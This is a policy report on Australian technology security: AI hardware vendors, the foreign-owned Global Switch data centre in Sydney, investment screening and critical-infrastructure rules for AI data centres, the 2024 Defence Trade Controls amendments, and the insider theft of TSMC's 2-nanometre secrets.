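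The contract should let the company return any server that fails. The Strategist's *Building trust into tech* describes measures from five Indo-Pacific countries, including signed vendor statements, exit rights and a duty to report security incidents. A buyer has reason to be wary of a broker that refuses all of these.

### Banning vendors or testing products

Opponents of the 5G decision mostly pointed to its cost. A study that Huawei commissioned from Oxford Economics estimated that excluding the company would cost Australia up to A$12 billion in GDP by 2035. Huawei had an obvious interest in a high estimate, and a writer in The Strategist knew of no independent one. But the Lowy Institute also expected a more expensive network, possibly of lower quality, and removing a major bidder is unlikely to have made equipment cheaper.

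The Lowy Institute also expected the 5G decision to cause political harm. In 2020 China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. That November its embassy gave journalists a list of 14 complaints, which included the 5G decision and Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Australia made that call shortly before the first restrictions, so we cannot tell how much of the damage the 5G decision caused. Banning Ascend chips now would probably provoke less anger, because Huawei has little Australian AI business to lose.

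The best argument for excluding a vendor is that inspection cannot protect a buyer from updates the vendor writes later. This applies fully to AI hardware, which needs new drivers and firmware every few months. But exclusion does not protect buyers from worn GPUs, fake switches or malware left by a previous tenant, and a list of approved brands could make buyers less careful about these risks. The Super Micro boards with the faulty signature check would have passed any test of foreign control that Australia is likely to adopt.

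Testing can also create false confidence. A server that passes a week of checks is probably genuine and running the maker's firmware, but the company might tell customers it is "verified secure", which claims much more than the checks support.

Australia should exclude a vendor from hospitals, power grids, classified systems and similar settings if a hostile government could do serious harm there through the vendor's later updates. It should require acceptance tests for other important hardware, whatever the brand. Data centres above a certain size should have the same duty as electricity companies to assess their suppliers. The government could also pay a university laboratory to take apart samples of suspect hardware, including one or two Ascend chips, since BIS has said it will not pursue people who obtain them for that purpose.

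## Global Switch: foreign ownership of a Sydney data centre

An organisation can refuse to buy Chinese servers and still keep its own servers in a building with Chinese owners. Australia's Department of Defence was in that position from December 2016, when Chinese investors bought 49% of Global Switch, a London-based data centre company. Global Switch had two adjacent data centres in Ultimo, near the centre of Sydney, where Defence rented space.

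### The purchase and the long exit

DatacenterDynamics reports that the investors paid £2.4 billion through a consortium called Elegant Jubilee. By 2019 Chinese shareholders, led by the steelmaker Jiangsu Shagang Group, owned almost all of Global Switch, according to iTnews' *Defence vacates Global Switch a year ahead of lease expiry*.

The Australian government allowed the purchase with conditions. The Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB), which advises the Treasurer on foreign purchases, monitors those conditions. To comply, the Australian business operated separately from the rest of the group from December 2016, according to TheLawyerMag's *$2.12bn Global Switch sale is on with assist from Allens*. Global Switch kept a financial interest in the business but had less say in running it.

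The New Daily's *Defence files to be moved out of data hub after Chinese buy-in* (2017) reports that the site held classified material in 2017, including sensitive Defence and intelligence files. But iTnews' *Govt agencies agree to leave Global Switch data centre by 2022* reports that the Department of Home Affairs kept only unclassified and "protected" data there, and that Defence's use was similar. Both accounts may be right, because "protected" is a classification, one level below secret, and Defence had moved its most sensitive data out in May 2020.

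Defence had planned to move out by September 2020, when its ten-year lease ended, at a cost of up to A$200 million. It missed that date and in October 2020 signed a new lease, worth A$53.5 million and running until September 2025, according to iTnews' *Defence delays Global Switch data centre exit by up to five years*. The lease's value later rose to A$60.4 million. Defence finished moving out by June 2024, nearly four years late but more than a year before the new lease ended. Three other agencies, including Home Affairs, had left by July 2022 under a separate A$115 million project, as iTnews' *Home Affairs, ASIC, ACMA leave Global Switch data centre* reports.

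Defence does not appear to have published the final cost of its move. The A$200 million was an early estimate, and Defence would have had to pay some rent wherever it kept the data. It says the Ultimo data went to an Australian-owned data centre. This was probably one belonging to Canberra Data Centres, which signed a ten-year, A$92 million contract with Defence in 2022. Defence also buys cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, so leaving a Chinese-owned building did not end its dependence on foreign companies.

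In October 2024 the Australian asset manager HMC Capital agreed to buy the Ultimo business. The seller, Global Switch (2024), gave the price as A$2.12 billion, but iTnews' *Global Switch Australia to come back under local ownership in $1.94bn deal* put it at almost A$1.94 billion. The site then had 26 megawatts of capacity. Its new owner, HMC Digital Infrastructure (2025), has since received planning approval to upgrade it to 88 megawatts.

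### No known compromise

There is no public evidence that Global Switch's owners, or anyone acting through them, ever accessed government data at Ultimo. In February 2021 the head of the Department of Defence, Moriarty (2021), said that Defence's data was safe and that the Australian government had full operational control over access to it. He described round-the-clock guards and cameras on site, a secure network gateway and a Defence team watching for cyberattacks.

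Nobody has offered evidence against Moriarty's account, though he was defending his own department's decision to stay, and a government that found an intrusion might well keep it secret. Home Affairs added its own safeguards while it prepared to leave. Its then secretary, Michael Pezzullo, declined to describe them in case the details helped adversaries defeat them.

The decision to leave was therefore a precaution against what Beijing might later order a company to do, like the 2018 decision on 5G suppliers. It also had a political side. A government speech to Parliament in June 2021 called the data centre "a lightning rod in the public square" (Department of Defence, 2021).

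### What the owner of a building can do

A data centre landlord provides space, electricity, cooling and security, and the tenant installs its own servers in a locked hall or cage. The landlord does not need passwords to the tenant's systems, but it controls much of the servers' physical environment.

| What the owner could try | What gets in the way | What the tenant still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Send its own staff or contractors into the hall | The tenant's locks, cameras and vetted guards | A dishonest or careless insider |
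| Take a drive and read it | Encryption, with the keys kept elsewhere | Losing the drive, or poorly protected keys |
| Tap the network cables | Encrypted traffic | The owner learning which sites communicate, and how much |
| Turn off the power or cooling | The contract, and a second site ready to take over | An outage |
| Study its customers | Very little | The owner knowing their names, floor space, power use and repair schedules |

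Encryption works best on data that is stored or being transmitted. A processor has to decrypt data to work on it, so someone with enough time alone with a running server could attack the data while it is decrypted. The H100 has a mode that makes this harder by encrypting what passes between the GPU and the server's main processor, but the tenant has to turn it on.

Power use reveals more about an AI company than about most tenants. A large training run can use thousands of GPUs for weeks, so a landlord reading the meter could guess when the company had started training a new model, though not what the model was for.

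Defence was better protected than most customers of an AI data centre would be, because it controlled its own hall. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud operator depends on the operator's administrators, who can install software on the machines and decide who logs in. A foreign shareholder with influence over that operator is therefore a greater risk than one with the same influence over a landlord. Australian law covers both, but does not always distinguish clearly between them.

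### Screening foreign investors

Since January 2021 a foreign investor has had to notify the Treasurer before buying a direct interest, usually 10% or more, in a "national security business", whatever the price. These include businesses that are responsible for critical infrastructure or hold classified government information. The Treasurer can block a purchase or attach conditions. Moriarty gives security vetting and limits on the involvement of non-citizens as examples, and says the Treasurer can reopen an approval in exceptional circumstances.

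The same purchase would need approval today because of the government data at Ultimo. The government could already impose conditions in 2016, so the main gains since then are that investors must give notice of smaller investments and that the government can respond if an investor or the risk changes later.

Screening also covers investors from countries other than China. MinterEllison's *M&A and digital assets in Australia* notes that Blackstone, an American investment company, needed FIRB approval to buy the data centre company AirTrunk for about A$24 billion, in a deal announced in 2024.

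### Critical infrastructure duties

The SOCI Act currently covers a data centre mainly because of whose data it handles. HWL Ebsworth's *Under lock and (SO)CI* explains that a provider comes under the Act if it knows it handles data critical to the government or to another critical infrastructure asset. Operators of those assets must notify their data providers, but a provider that never receives a notice may not know whether it is covered.

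A covered data centre must report cyber incidents and run a risk management programme. It must also give operational and ownership details to a register maintained by the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre (since renamed the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre), and report any changes. Investors who directly own at least 10% must report their interest too. This requirement helps with honest investors, but someone who has hidden their stake is unlikely to report it.

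The definition also affects foreign investment screening. A new data centre that trains models only for private companies may not be critical infrastructure under the current test. If nothing else makes it a national security business, the rule that requires screening at any purchase price does not apply. A foreign developer would usually still need approval to buy vacant commercial land for the site, but a foreign investor who joined later might not need approval.

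A July 2026 consultation paper from the Department of Home Affairs proposes a simpler test. White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act* says the test would cover "major shared physical infrastructure", with a threshold based on 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Large cloud companies and certified government hosts could also qualify. Submissions closed on 31 July, and the department was still considering them when Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Security of Critical Infrastructure* described the proposals.

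A customer can pass the US remote access threshold with much less power than that. The 28 B300 servers it takes draw only about 0.4 megawatts:

28 × 14 kilowatts = 392 kilowatts

A small AI data centre could therefore need a US licence to serve a Chinese-owned customer and still fall below Australia's proposed threshold for facilities. The word "shared" might also exclude a large centre built for a single company, unless the final law covers it another way.

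The government has separately proposed letting the Home Affairs minister impose conditions on a critical infrastructure company, such as a minimum number of Australian directors, when its ownership or control creates a material security risk. A company could then face conditions from two ministers over the same shareholder. White & Case notes that it is unclear how the proposed conditions would fit with those from FIRB.

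### Certification for government data

The Hosting Certification Framework sets security and governance standards for companies that host sensitive or classified government data, including controls on their supply chains. It began in 2021 and responds directly to the problem at Ultimo. At the higher of its original two levels, the provider lets the government set conditions on its ownership and control. At the lower level, the provider accepts financial penalties or similar terms that reduce the cost to taxpayers if a change of owner forces an agency to move.

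*Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that the Department of Home Affairs proposed stronger standards in April 2026. The framework matters only to companies that want this government work, so an AI data centre with private customers can ignore it. Those customers could still seek similar protection through a lease that lets them leave at the landlord's expense if the owner changes. Such a clause would have put Defence in a much stronger position in 2016.

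### What the government expects of developers

On 23 March 2026 the Australian Government published its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, which apply to new and expanded sites. The government expects developers to consider national security and data sovereignty, protect sensitive data and limit access to people entitled to it. Most of the text concerns electricity, water, jobs and local research.

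The expectations are not law, but the government gives priority in federal assessments to the proposals that match them best, and says it will not prioritise energy-intensive projects that fall well short. Data Centres Australia, an industry group, supports the intent but says there are no clear criteria for judging a proposal, according to Pinsent Masons. That criticism is fair for the security wording, which a developer could claim to satisfy with almost any security measure.

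Firmer rules may follow the expectations. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced national AI standards that would build on them. According to Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, the standards will legally require data centres to underwrite their own new power supply. The September consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), groups its requirements for large data centres under energy, water, costs, communities and skills, and discusses security under its conditions for AI training.

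### A new AI data centre in western Sydney

Suppose a developer plans a data centre with 2,000 eight-GPU B300 servers, which would draw about 28 megawatts before cooling. A Singapore fund will own 30% of the company. The cooling units and backup power systems will come from a Chinese manufacturer, and the developer will lease the GPUs from an American finance company.

If the company will host government or other critical data, the fund should expect to notify the Treasurer before it invests. If a foreign government owns a large enough part of the fund, it will probably need approval anyway. The Treasurer's officials would want to know who put money into the fund, what information its directors will receive and whether it can choose the managers. A condition that keeps the fund's staff away from customer systems would have little effect on the fund, since it is supposed to be buying a share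 of the profits.

An investor can also gain influence by lending. Foreign lenders often need no approval for an ordinary commercial loan, even though they may be able to take over the site if the borrower defaults. The developer should therefore disclose its main lenders as well as its shareholders.

Buying cooling and power equipment does not in itself require Australian approval. The manufacturer may have a remote maintenance connection, and a hostile command sent through it could stop the cooling. At this density, the servers would then have to shut down within minutes. Encrypting customers' data would not reduce this risk, because the equipment does not handle that data. The developer can instead disconnect the remote link, train local technicians and keep spare controllers from another company.

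The new SOCI rules on remote access to critical components would suit this risk well, but they don't cover data centres. The proposed vendor directions could force a covered operator to replace the equipment later, which would cost much more than choosing a different supplier now.

The finance company owns the leased GPUs, the data centre holds them and customers use them. Astris Law warns that suppliers and hosts can come under the SOCI Act without realising it, and that who bears its duties often depends on contracts. The lease should list the serial number of every GPU and forbid either party to remove one without telling the other. It should also specify who will obtain export permits when the lease ends, because the finance company will then want to sell 16,000 used GPUs.

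### Who has to record the chips

No Australian law appears to require this data centre to report which AI chips it has. The critical infrastructure register collects information about operations and ownership but not an inventory of processors, and the March expectations do not mention one.

For government systems, ASD's *Information Security Manual* calls for an up-to-date, regularly checked register of networked equipment. The operator does not routinely send this register to anyone outside the organisation. A FIRB approval could include a duty to report chips, but the Treasurer would have to impose it on each investor separately, and it would not apply to Australian-owned data centres.

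In practice, the finance company will keep the best list of the GPUs, because they are its collateral. Home Affairs could start a national chip register by having covered data centres add chip serial numbers to what they already report. The 1-megawatt threshold would exclude most office server rooms, but it would also miss some small sites with the newest GPUs. A threshold based on the chips' total processing performance would work better for the register.

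### Foreign money and its risks

Australian investors alone are unlikely to provide enough money to build AI data centres. The September consultation paper says Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment", and gives national security as one reason. A domestic AI laboratory needs somewhere to run its models, and a foreign-owned data centre in Sydney is at least subject to Australian courts and inspectors, unlike one overseas.

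Investors do have other choices. Pinsent Masons reports that the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, has warned that poorly designed technology laws could deter them. The Business Council, which represents large companies, made a similar argument in The Queenslander's *Don’t scare off data centre investment* (2026). A possible US tax on Australian data centre projects, described in Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026), may also make American investment harder to attract.

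The sale at Ultimo shows that Australian investors will pay a high price for an established, well-located site, but it is weaker evidence that they would finance dozens of new ones.

People who want tighter rules worry most about hidden investors. The Star's *Australia spy chief warns of data centre, AI risks* (2026) reports that Mike Burgess, who now heads ASIO, warned in November 2026 that data centres and AI could expose the country to foreign interference. Astro Awani's *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif*, which relays a Russian news agency's account of his interview, says he described a foreign state secretly investing in a data centre to gain physical or remote access. The example was hypothetical and did not describe a case ASIO had announced.

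Global Shield Australia wants the stricter SOCI rules to cover data centres that train general-purpose advanced AI models, or that host such models for critical infrastructure. Good Ancestors Policy says an attack on one AI data centre could disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. That risk is a strong argument for the rules on remote access and suppliers, which would also apply to Australian-owned sites, but a weaker one for banning foreign shareholders, since an Australian owner can buy the same vulnerable cooling system.

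The government should welcome foreign investors who disclose their backers and accept limits on access, and refuse the rest. It should be stricter with shareholders in companies that operate the GPUs than with those that only own the building. It should set its conditions before customers move in, because Defence needed seven years to leave the Ultimo data centre.

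## The 2024 controls on sharing technology inside Australia

Until September 2024, an engineer in Sydney needed a permit to email a controlled chip design to Shanghai, but not to give it to a visitor from Shanghai in Australia. Parliament closed most of that gap by amending the Defence Trade Controls Act. The change matters most to quantum firms and university laboratories.

### What the Act already covered

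Customs law controls goods that leave the country, while the Defence Trade Controls Act deals mainly with technology that can leave without being physically shipped. Section 10, in force since April 2016, makes it an offence for someone in Australia to supply technology on the DSGL to someone overseas without a permit. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2012) defines supply to include giving access, so a Melbourne professor who sends a colleague in Singapore the password to a folder of controlled designs has supplied those designs.

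The Act also covered brokers and the publication of technology on the Munitions List. Dual-use technology, which includes most chip research, can be published without approval unless the government issues a notice prohibiting it.

Pressure for the 2024 changes came largely from the US government, which already treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The Australian Department of Defence's *Impact Analysis Strengthening Australia’s Export Control Framework* (2023) explains that Australia could be exempt from US arms licensing only if the US Secretary of State certified that its controls were comparable.

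### The three new offences

Section 10A makes it an offence to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. A foreign person is anyone other than an Australian citizen, permanent resident, company or government body. The offence covers all listed technology and software but not goods, so selling a GPU server to a foreign buyer in Sydney does not breach it. Sharing technology with an employee counts as supplying it to another person, so a chip firm may need a permit before a new foreign engineer opens its design files.

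Most people from friendly countries are exempt from these controls. The Australian Department of Defence's *Export Control Changes* (2024) gives the Foreign Country List as of December 2024, which has 31 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and India. China, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan are not on it. Taiwan's absence is awkward for chip designers because a Taiwanese foundry engineer visiting Sydney is not exempt.

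Other exceptions cover certain government employees and people who hold a security clearance at roughly the secret level from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand or the United States. A "build-to-print" exception, which applies only to section 10A, lets a company give a manufacturer enough information to make a component, but not enough to work out the design of the whole product. An Australian designer who emails the layout of a listed chip to a foundry in Taiwan comes under section 10 instead, and would probably need a permit.

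Section 10B applies to people overseas who receive controlled goods or technology from Australia and pass them on, even within the same country. It covers the Munitions List, except firearms, and two shorter lists of especially sensitive dual-use items. It applies only if the original export required a permit. The offence does not apply to dual-use items passed on within, to or from a country on the Foreign Country List. It expires after six months for items on the Sensitive List and after 12 months for the rest.

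Section 10B is a weak control on AI servers. If a Sydney company sells servers to a buyer in Johor, 10B can cover the buyer's resale only if the servers are on one of the two sensitive lists. Even then, a buyer whose servers were on the Sensitive List could store them for six months and then sell them to someone in Shenzhen without breaking Australian law. The government could set a longer period for the planned AI chip entries by regulation, but it would still have to get hold of a Malaysian reseller to prosecute one.

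**Section 10C** covers Australians overseas who help foreigners there with items on the Munitions List. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Guidance and Examples* (2024) gives the example of a foreign company that recovers a crashed surveillance aircraft and asks an Australian to explain what the aircraft can do. Routine maintenance of lawfully supplied equipment is exempt, but upgrades are not. The offence excludes dual-use technology, so an Australian engineer who takes a job improving an ordinary chip factory in Shenzhen does not breach 10C, though she could if she helped design a chip specially made for a missile.

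### Penalties and proof

Each offence carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 2,500 penalty units, or both. At the November 2024 rate of A$330 a unit, the maximum fine was A$825,000. The offences began on 1 September 2024, but criminal penalties applied only to conduct from 1 March 2025, so organisations had six months to prepare.

To convict someone of sharing controlled technology, prosecutors must prove fault on every point except the technical one of whether the supply falls within the federal Parliament's constitutional powers. A supervisor who honestly and reasonably believed that a student was an Australian citizen would be hard to convict. Startup Daily's report that people could go to prison for sharing quantum technology by accident is therefore misleading.

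Poor record-keeping is easier to punish, because failing to keep a required record carries a fine of up to 30 penalty units, or A$9,900 at the same rate, without proof of intent. Suppliers must keep records for five years, and most of the exceptions do not remove this duty. For an exempt supply, however, the record needs to include only the technology and the country, not the recipient's name or the date, so it would be of little use to an investigator trying to find out who leaked a design.

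### What counts as technology

The DSGL defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". It can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulas, algorithms and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training, working knowledge and advice. A person can therefore supply technology through a conversation in a laboratory.

The controls do not cover information already in the public domain or technology from fundamental research. Research counts as fundamental if scientists intend to publish the results, or ordinarily would, without security restrictions, including any imposed by a private contract. The Act's exemption for fundamental research covers technology but not software, so unpublished code for designing a listed chip may need a permit even in an otherwise open project.

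The table applies these rules to sharing with a non-exempt foreign person in Australia.

| What the person receives | Permit needed? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper | No | Nothing under 10A, though publishing munitions technology needs approval beforehand |
| A lecture in a regular university course | No | An invitation-only talk that includes unpublished controlled details |
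| A layout file for a listed chip | Yes, if the project is secret | Probably no permit if the file comes from research meant for publication |
| A process recipe needed to make a listed chip | Yes, if the owner keeps it secret | The recipe is already public |
| Laboratory training | Yes, if it passes on controlled know-how | The training is part of an ordinary course, or covers only the basic operation of unlisted equipment |

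Layout files are the hardest of these to classify. Chip researchers usually publish a circuit's performance and a description of how it works, not the full layout. The Act exempts technology produced "in the course of" fundamental research, which seems to include an unpublished layout kept on a research group's server. But the department's guidance says technology not intended for publication falls outside the exemption. A university that wants certainty can ask DEC for an assessment.

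### A doctoral student in a quantum chip group

A hypothetical university group in Sydney designs chips to control quantum computers. One design works a few degrees above absolute zero and meets the tests in entry 3A901. A doctoral student joins from Singapore, which has good relations with Australia but is not on the Foreign Country List.

In her first year she takes courses, reads published papers and learns to use standard equipment, none of which requires a permit. She then starts a thesis project whose results the group plans to publish. This should count as fundamental research, and there is no deadline for publishing. The supervisor can discuss the design with her freely, though he should check any unpublished design software first.

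In the student's third year, a start-up pays the group to improve the chip and wants to keep the new layout and process recipe secret, so the group no longer intends to publish this part of the work. The supervisor or the university now needs a 10A permit for her before he gives her access to the new folder. DEC issues these permits for one recipient at a time, so a second student from Singapore would need another.

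The start-up might instead agree to publication after two years. According to Australian Department of Defence slides, even a temporary restriction disqualifies research until it lapses. The Act mentions only restrictions connected with security or defence, so the university could argue that a commercial delay does not disqualify the research. But testing that argument would be unwise because it would put a student's degree at risk.

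DEC judges 10A applications against three criteria. The first is whether sharing the technology could harm Australia's military capability or strengthen an adversary's. The second is whether the technology could reach countries or groups connected with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or major instability. The third is the damage that a refusal could do to Australian research and industry. A student from Singapore would probably get a permit under these criteria. Exports face 12 criteria, including one on human rights abuses that the 10A list lacks, although the minister can consider other matters.

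The permit would need to cover travel too. If the student goes home for a month and opens the folder there, the university is supplying technology overseas under section 10. If she carries the files on a laptop, customs rules may apply instead. The department's August 2024 guide says the research exemption does not apply to customs exports, but its December slides say it does.

If the student became an Australian permanent resident, she would no longer need a 10A permit. If she graduates and joins a chip company in Singapore, the Act does not clearly cover what she tells her new colleagues from memory, because section 10B requires an earlier export or supply from Australia to someone overseas, and she learned the recipe in Sydney. A confidentiality agreement might help, but the university would have to find out that she had broken it.

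### Permit-free sharing with Britain and the United States

In return for the new offences, Australia got easier trade with Britain and the United States, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact. The arrangement includes the permit exception for goods sent to the two countries, and also covers technology and services.

The supplier must register with DEC, enrol in the scheme and notify DEC before any supply out of Australia. The recipient must be a citizen, permanent resident, company or government body of one of the three countries, and must also be in one of them. An Australian laboratory could use the scheme to send a layout to an American colleague in Boston, but not while that colleague was visiting Singapore.

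The scheme excludes designated Australian military products, which Australia normally supplies under agreements between governments. It also excludes a list of goods and technologies that largely mirrors the American and British exclusions and partly reflects international commitments. Most of the other exceptions don't apply to these items either, which can produce odd results. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Compliance Session* (2025), an exporter asked about returning excluded American technical data to its original manufacturer during a visit to Australia. Defence Export Controls replied that the exporter would generally need a permit if no exemption applied.

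Some American exports to Australia still need a licence. The department estimated that the arrangement would cover 70% of US defence exports to Australia under American arms rules, and 80% of defence trade under US dual-use rules. Suppliers would still need licences for much of the rest. At the same session, another exporter said US licences were still needed for items in 3A901.b, part of the American entry on very cold electronics, and for the related software and know-how. DEC neither confirmed nor denied this, but said the partners' rules "are not identical". An Australian quantum group should therefore check with its American supplier before planning an experiment around such a part.

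### What the permit figures show

The Australian Department of Defence issued 578 permits under the Act in the year to June 2026 (*Defence Export Controls Summary Report*, 2026), up 20% from 482 the year before (*Defence Export Controls Summary Report*, 2025). The increase is smaller than one might expect from three new offences, but the figures combine new and old offences, so nobody outside the department can tell how many permits were for sharing inside Australia.

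More organisations are asking whether the rules apply to them. DEC issued 714 export control assessments in 2025–26, up from 566. It also classed 18% of applications as sensitive or complex, up from 5% a year earlier. Even so, it finished 88% of those within its 35-day target and 83% of the simpler ones within 15 days. A five-week wait would inconvenience a student waiting to start an experiment, but probably wouldn't do serious harm.

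Few of the permits concern chips. Across all its export laws, the department counted 28 permits for electronics in 2025–26 and two for computers. Two is surprisingly low, given that the existing entry for fast computers probably covers H100 servers. Perhaps hardly anyone exports these servers, and some owners may send them abroad for repair without realising they need a permit.

The AUKUS arrangement has reduced paperwork but not eliminated it. North America's share of permits fell from 28% in 2023–24 to 14% in 2025–26. But exporters still received about 400 permits for American and British end users last year, based on adding the figures for the two parts of the DSGL, which may count some permits twice. Many of these permits were probably for excluded items, and others may have gone to exporters who have not enrolled.

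### Costs, complaints and enforcement

Before the law passed, the department estimated in its impact analysis that the law would bring a net benefit of A$614 million over ten years. Keeping the old system would cost A$706 million over that time, compared with A$93 million under the new one. The department estimated a benefit of A$605 million for a version without the additional exceptions that industry and universities had requested, so those exceptions added only about A$9 million. Most of the predicted benefit seems to come from easier trade with Britain and the United States, which does little to help a quantum laboratory whose students come from Singapore and China.

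These are forecasts by the department that wanted the law. It promised to evaluate the results three years after the changes took effect, which would be around September 2027.

Universities worried most about the research exemption. Universities Australia (2024), which represents the sector, told the Senate inquiry that the wording of "fundamental research" and the other exceptions was a pressing concern. The old exemption covered only basic research, which is done without a particular application in mind. The new one also covers applied research, and the department says it developed the definition with the higher education and research sector. This concession was important for chip research groups because almost all their work has a practical aim.

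Universities Australia also complained that it had too little time to study the amendments. The government had consulted selected organisations for about a year but gave the public only ten days in November 2023 to comment on the draft bill. The complaint was fair, especially because universities had not yet seen the draft regulations that would contain some of the exceptions.

The wider exemption does less for companies. The law firm Mallesons' *Enforcement starts now* warned employers to consider what the rules mean for staff who are not citizens or permanent residents. A small chip company could avoid the paperwork by hiring only Australians and people from listed countries. It would then have fewer engineers to choose from in a country already short of them, and the permit statistics would not show this effect.

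The Defence Teaming Centre's *Impact of Changes to the Defence Trade Controls Act on Industry* (2024), written by participants in a leadership course, found confusion about who counts as an employee. It also described compliance costs for small firms and risks to universities' work with foreign students. The participants interviewed mainly defence companies and industry groups before the penalties began, so the paper is weak evidence about chip firms.

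Michael Biercuk, head of the Australian quantum company Q-CTRL, wanted penalties in line with American ones. US law allows longer prison terms and unlimited fines, but American officials can also settle a case with a civil penalty, as they did with Boeing in 2024 for US$51 million. Australian officials cannot issue civil penalties for these offences, and the department says it found no broad support among industry and researchers for giving them that power. Biercuk still has a point, because a modest civil fine would suit a careless start-up better than a warning or a criminal trial.

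The department says it responds to honest mistakes with education and reserves prosecution for serious breaches. In June 2025, three months after penalties began, its compliance team was still setting up a programme of proactive audits. Its annual permit reports do not cover investigations or prosecutions, so they cannot show whether the threat of prison has changed anyone's behaviour.

The latest public independent review appears to be the Australian Department of Defence's *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012*. It drew on 61 written submissions, but the government tabled it in March 2024, before the new offences existed. The 2027 evaluation will need better data. DEC should start publishing the number of 10A permits, refusals and withdrawn applications for chips and quantum technology, and ask universities how many students changed projects because of the rules.

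## TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets: theft by insiders

Permit rules restrain only people who apply for permits. In Taiwan, engineers at TSMC let a former colleague use a phone to photograph confidential files about the company's 2-nanometre process, one of the most advanced ways of making chips. The courts have convicted four engineers, along with the Taiwanese unit of the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron and one of its employees. None of the charges involved a Chinese buyer.

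### Photographs for an equipment supplier

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC, where he worked to raise the share of usable chips on each wafer. He left to join the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which sells etching machines to TSMC and wanted TSMC to choose its machines for mass production at 2 nanometres. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that the stolen files would have helped Tokyo Electron Taiwan evaluate and improve the machines' performance.

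From August 2023, Chen Li-ming asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open files on their work laptops while he photographed the screens, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database he wanted, so between May 2024 and June 2025 he logged in with a colleague's username and password, without the colleague's knowledge, and sent his photographs to Chen Li-ming. The Hong Kong agency seems to be the only outlet that reported the use of a colleague's login. But the court's detention order of March 2026 confirms that Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying TSMC's secrets and sending them on, and denied only that this broke the National Security Act.

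Chen Wei-chieh's files included data on TSMC's 14-angstrom process, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). This is a 1.4-nanometre process, which TSMC has yet to put into mass production. Some reports say he took "14-nanometre" secrets, which would be about ten years out of date. This is probably a confusion with the legal category the process falls under, which covers everything below 14 nanometres.

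### How TSMC noticed

TSMC's internal monitoring found "abnormal access" to confidential files, and the company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. It has not disclosed exactly what the monitoring detected. Taiwanese newspapers have published a detailed account, which the law journal article *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026) summarises.

In that account, TSMC records who opens each file, when, from where, on which device and for how long. Software looks for odd patterns, such as bulk downloads or someone turning pages at a perfectly steady pace. While Chen Li-ming still worked at TSMC, he opened 2-nanometre files from home for about three minutes at a time, to avoid setting off a three-minute alarm, and took more than 400 photographs. These sessions were so alike that TSMC began to watch him. After he left, he met a current TSMC engineer at a Starbucks in Hsinchu, where the engineer logged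 in with valid permission and Chen photographed one page after another. The regular clicking set off an alert, and the café's security cameras had recorded Chen taking the photographs.

If the newspaper reports are right, TSMC had reason to question Chen before he left. Either way, the copying went on for nearly two years before the company complained. The monitoring produced good evidence for the trial but did not stop the files from leaving the company.

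It also seems to have missed Chen Wei-chieh, probably in part because TSMC's logs showed the name of the colleague whose password he had used. Prosecutors found him only after they discovered TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage and Chen Li-ming helped them trace the source. When Chen Wei-chieh heard about the investigation, he replaced his phone and work laptop.

### The charges and the verdicts

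Taiwan has four grades of trade secret offence, as 章 explains. For ordinary theft, prosecutors need a complaint from the owner. Penalties rise if the thief intends the secret to be used abroad, and rise again if the government has listed the technology as a "national core key technology". The most serious offence, economic espionage, is stealing a listed technology for a foreign state or an organisation it controls.

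Prosecutors relied mainly on the offence of taking a listed technology for use abroad, which carries three to ten years in prison. They did not have to show that any government had asked for the files. The offence took effect on 5 December 2023, four months after the photography began. This may be why the court convicted Wu of both an ordinary trade secret offence and a national security one.

| Defendant | What the court found | Sentence |
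|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Collected the photographs, five offences | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Copied files and sent them to Chen Li-ming | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Deleted Chen Li-ming's photographs | 10 months, suspended |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | NT$150 million (US$4.8 million), suspended on conditions |

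The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the two Chens' appeals on 30 July. Lu's appeal was still pending that day, and no later outcome has been reported.

Wu and Ko received much shorter sentences than the nine and seven years prosecutors had asked for, because both confessed and TSMC forgave them in writing. Prosecutors closed the case of another TSMC engineer, surnamed Liao, who did not intend the secrets to be used abroad and against whom TSMC made no complaint. 章 supposes that Liao had helped the investigation. Taiwanese companies want the same say over whether graver offences are prosecuted, so that they can spare minor participants who testify against the organisers. The government has refused because it sees a national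 interest in prosecuting these offences.

### The case against the supplier

Taiwan's National Security Act makes a company liable for an employee's theft at work unless it did its utmost to prevent the theft. Tokyo Electron Taiwan had internal rules with general warnings, but prosecutors found no concrete preventive measures. Prosecutors discovered the files in the company's cloud storage while checking whether it could use this defence.

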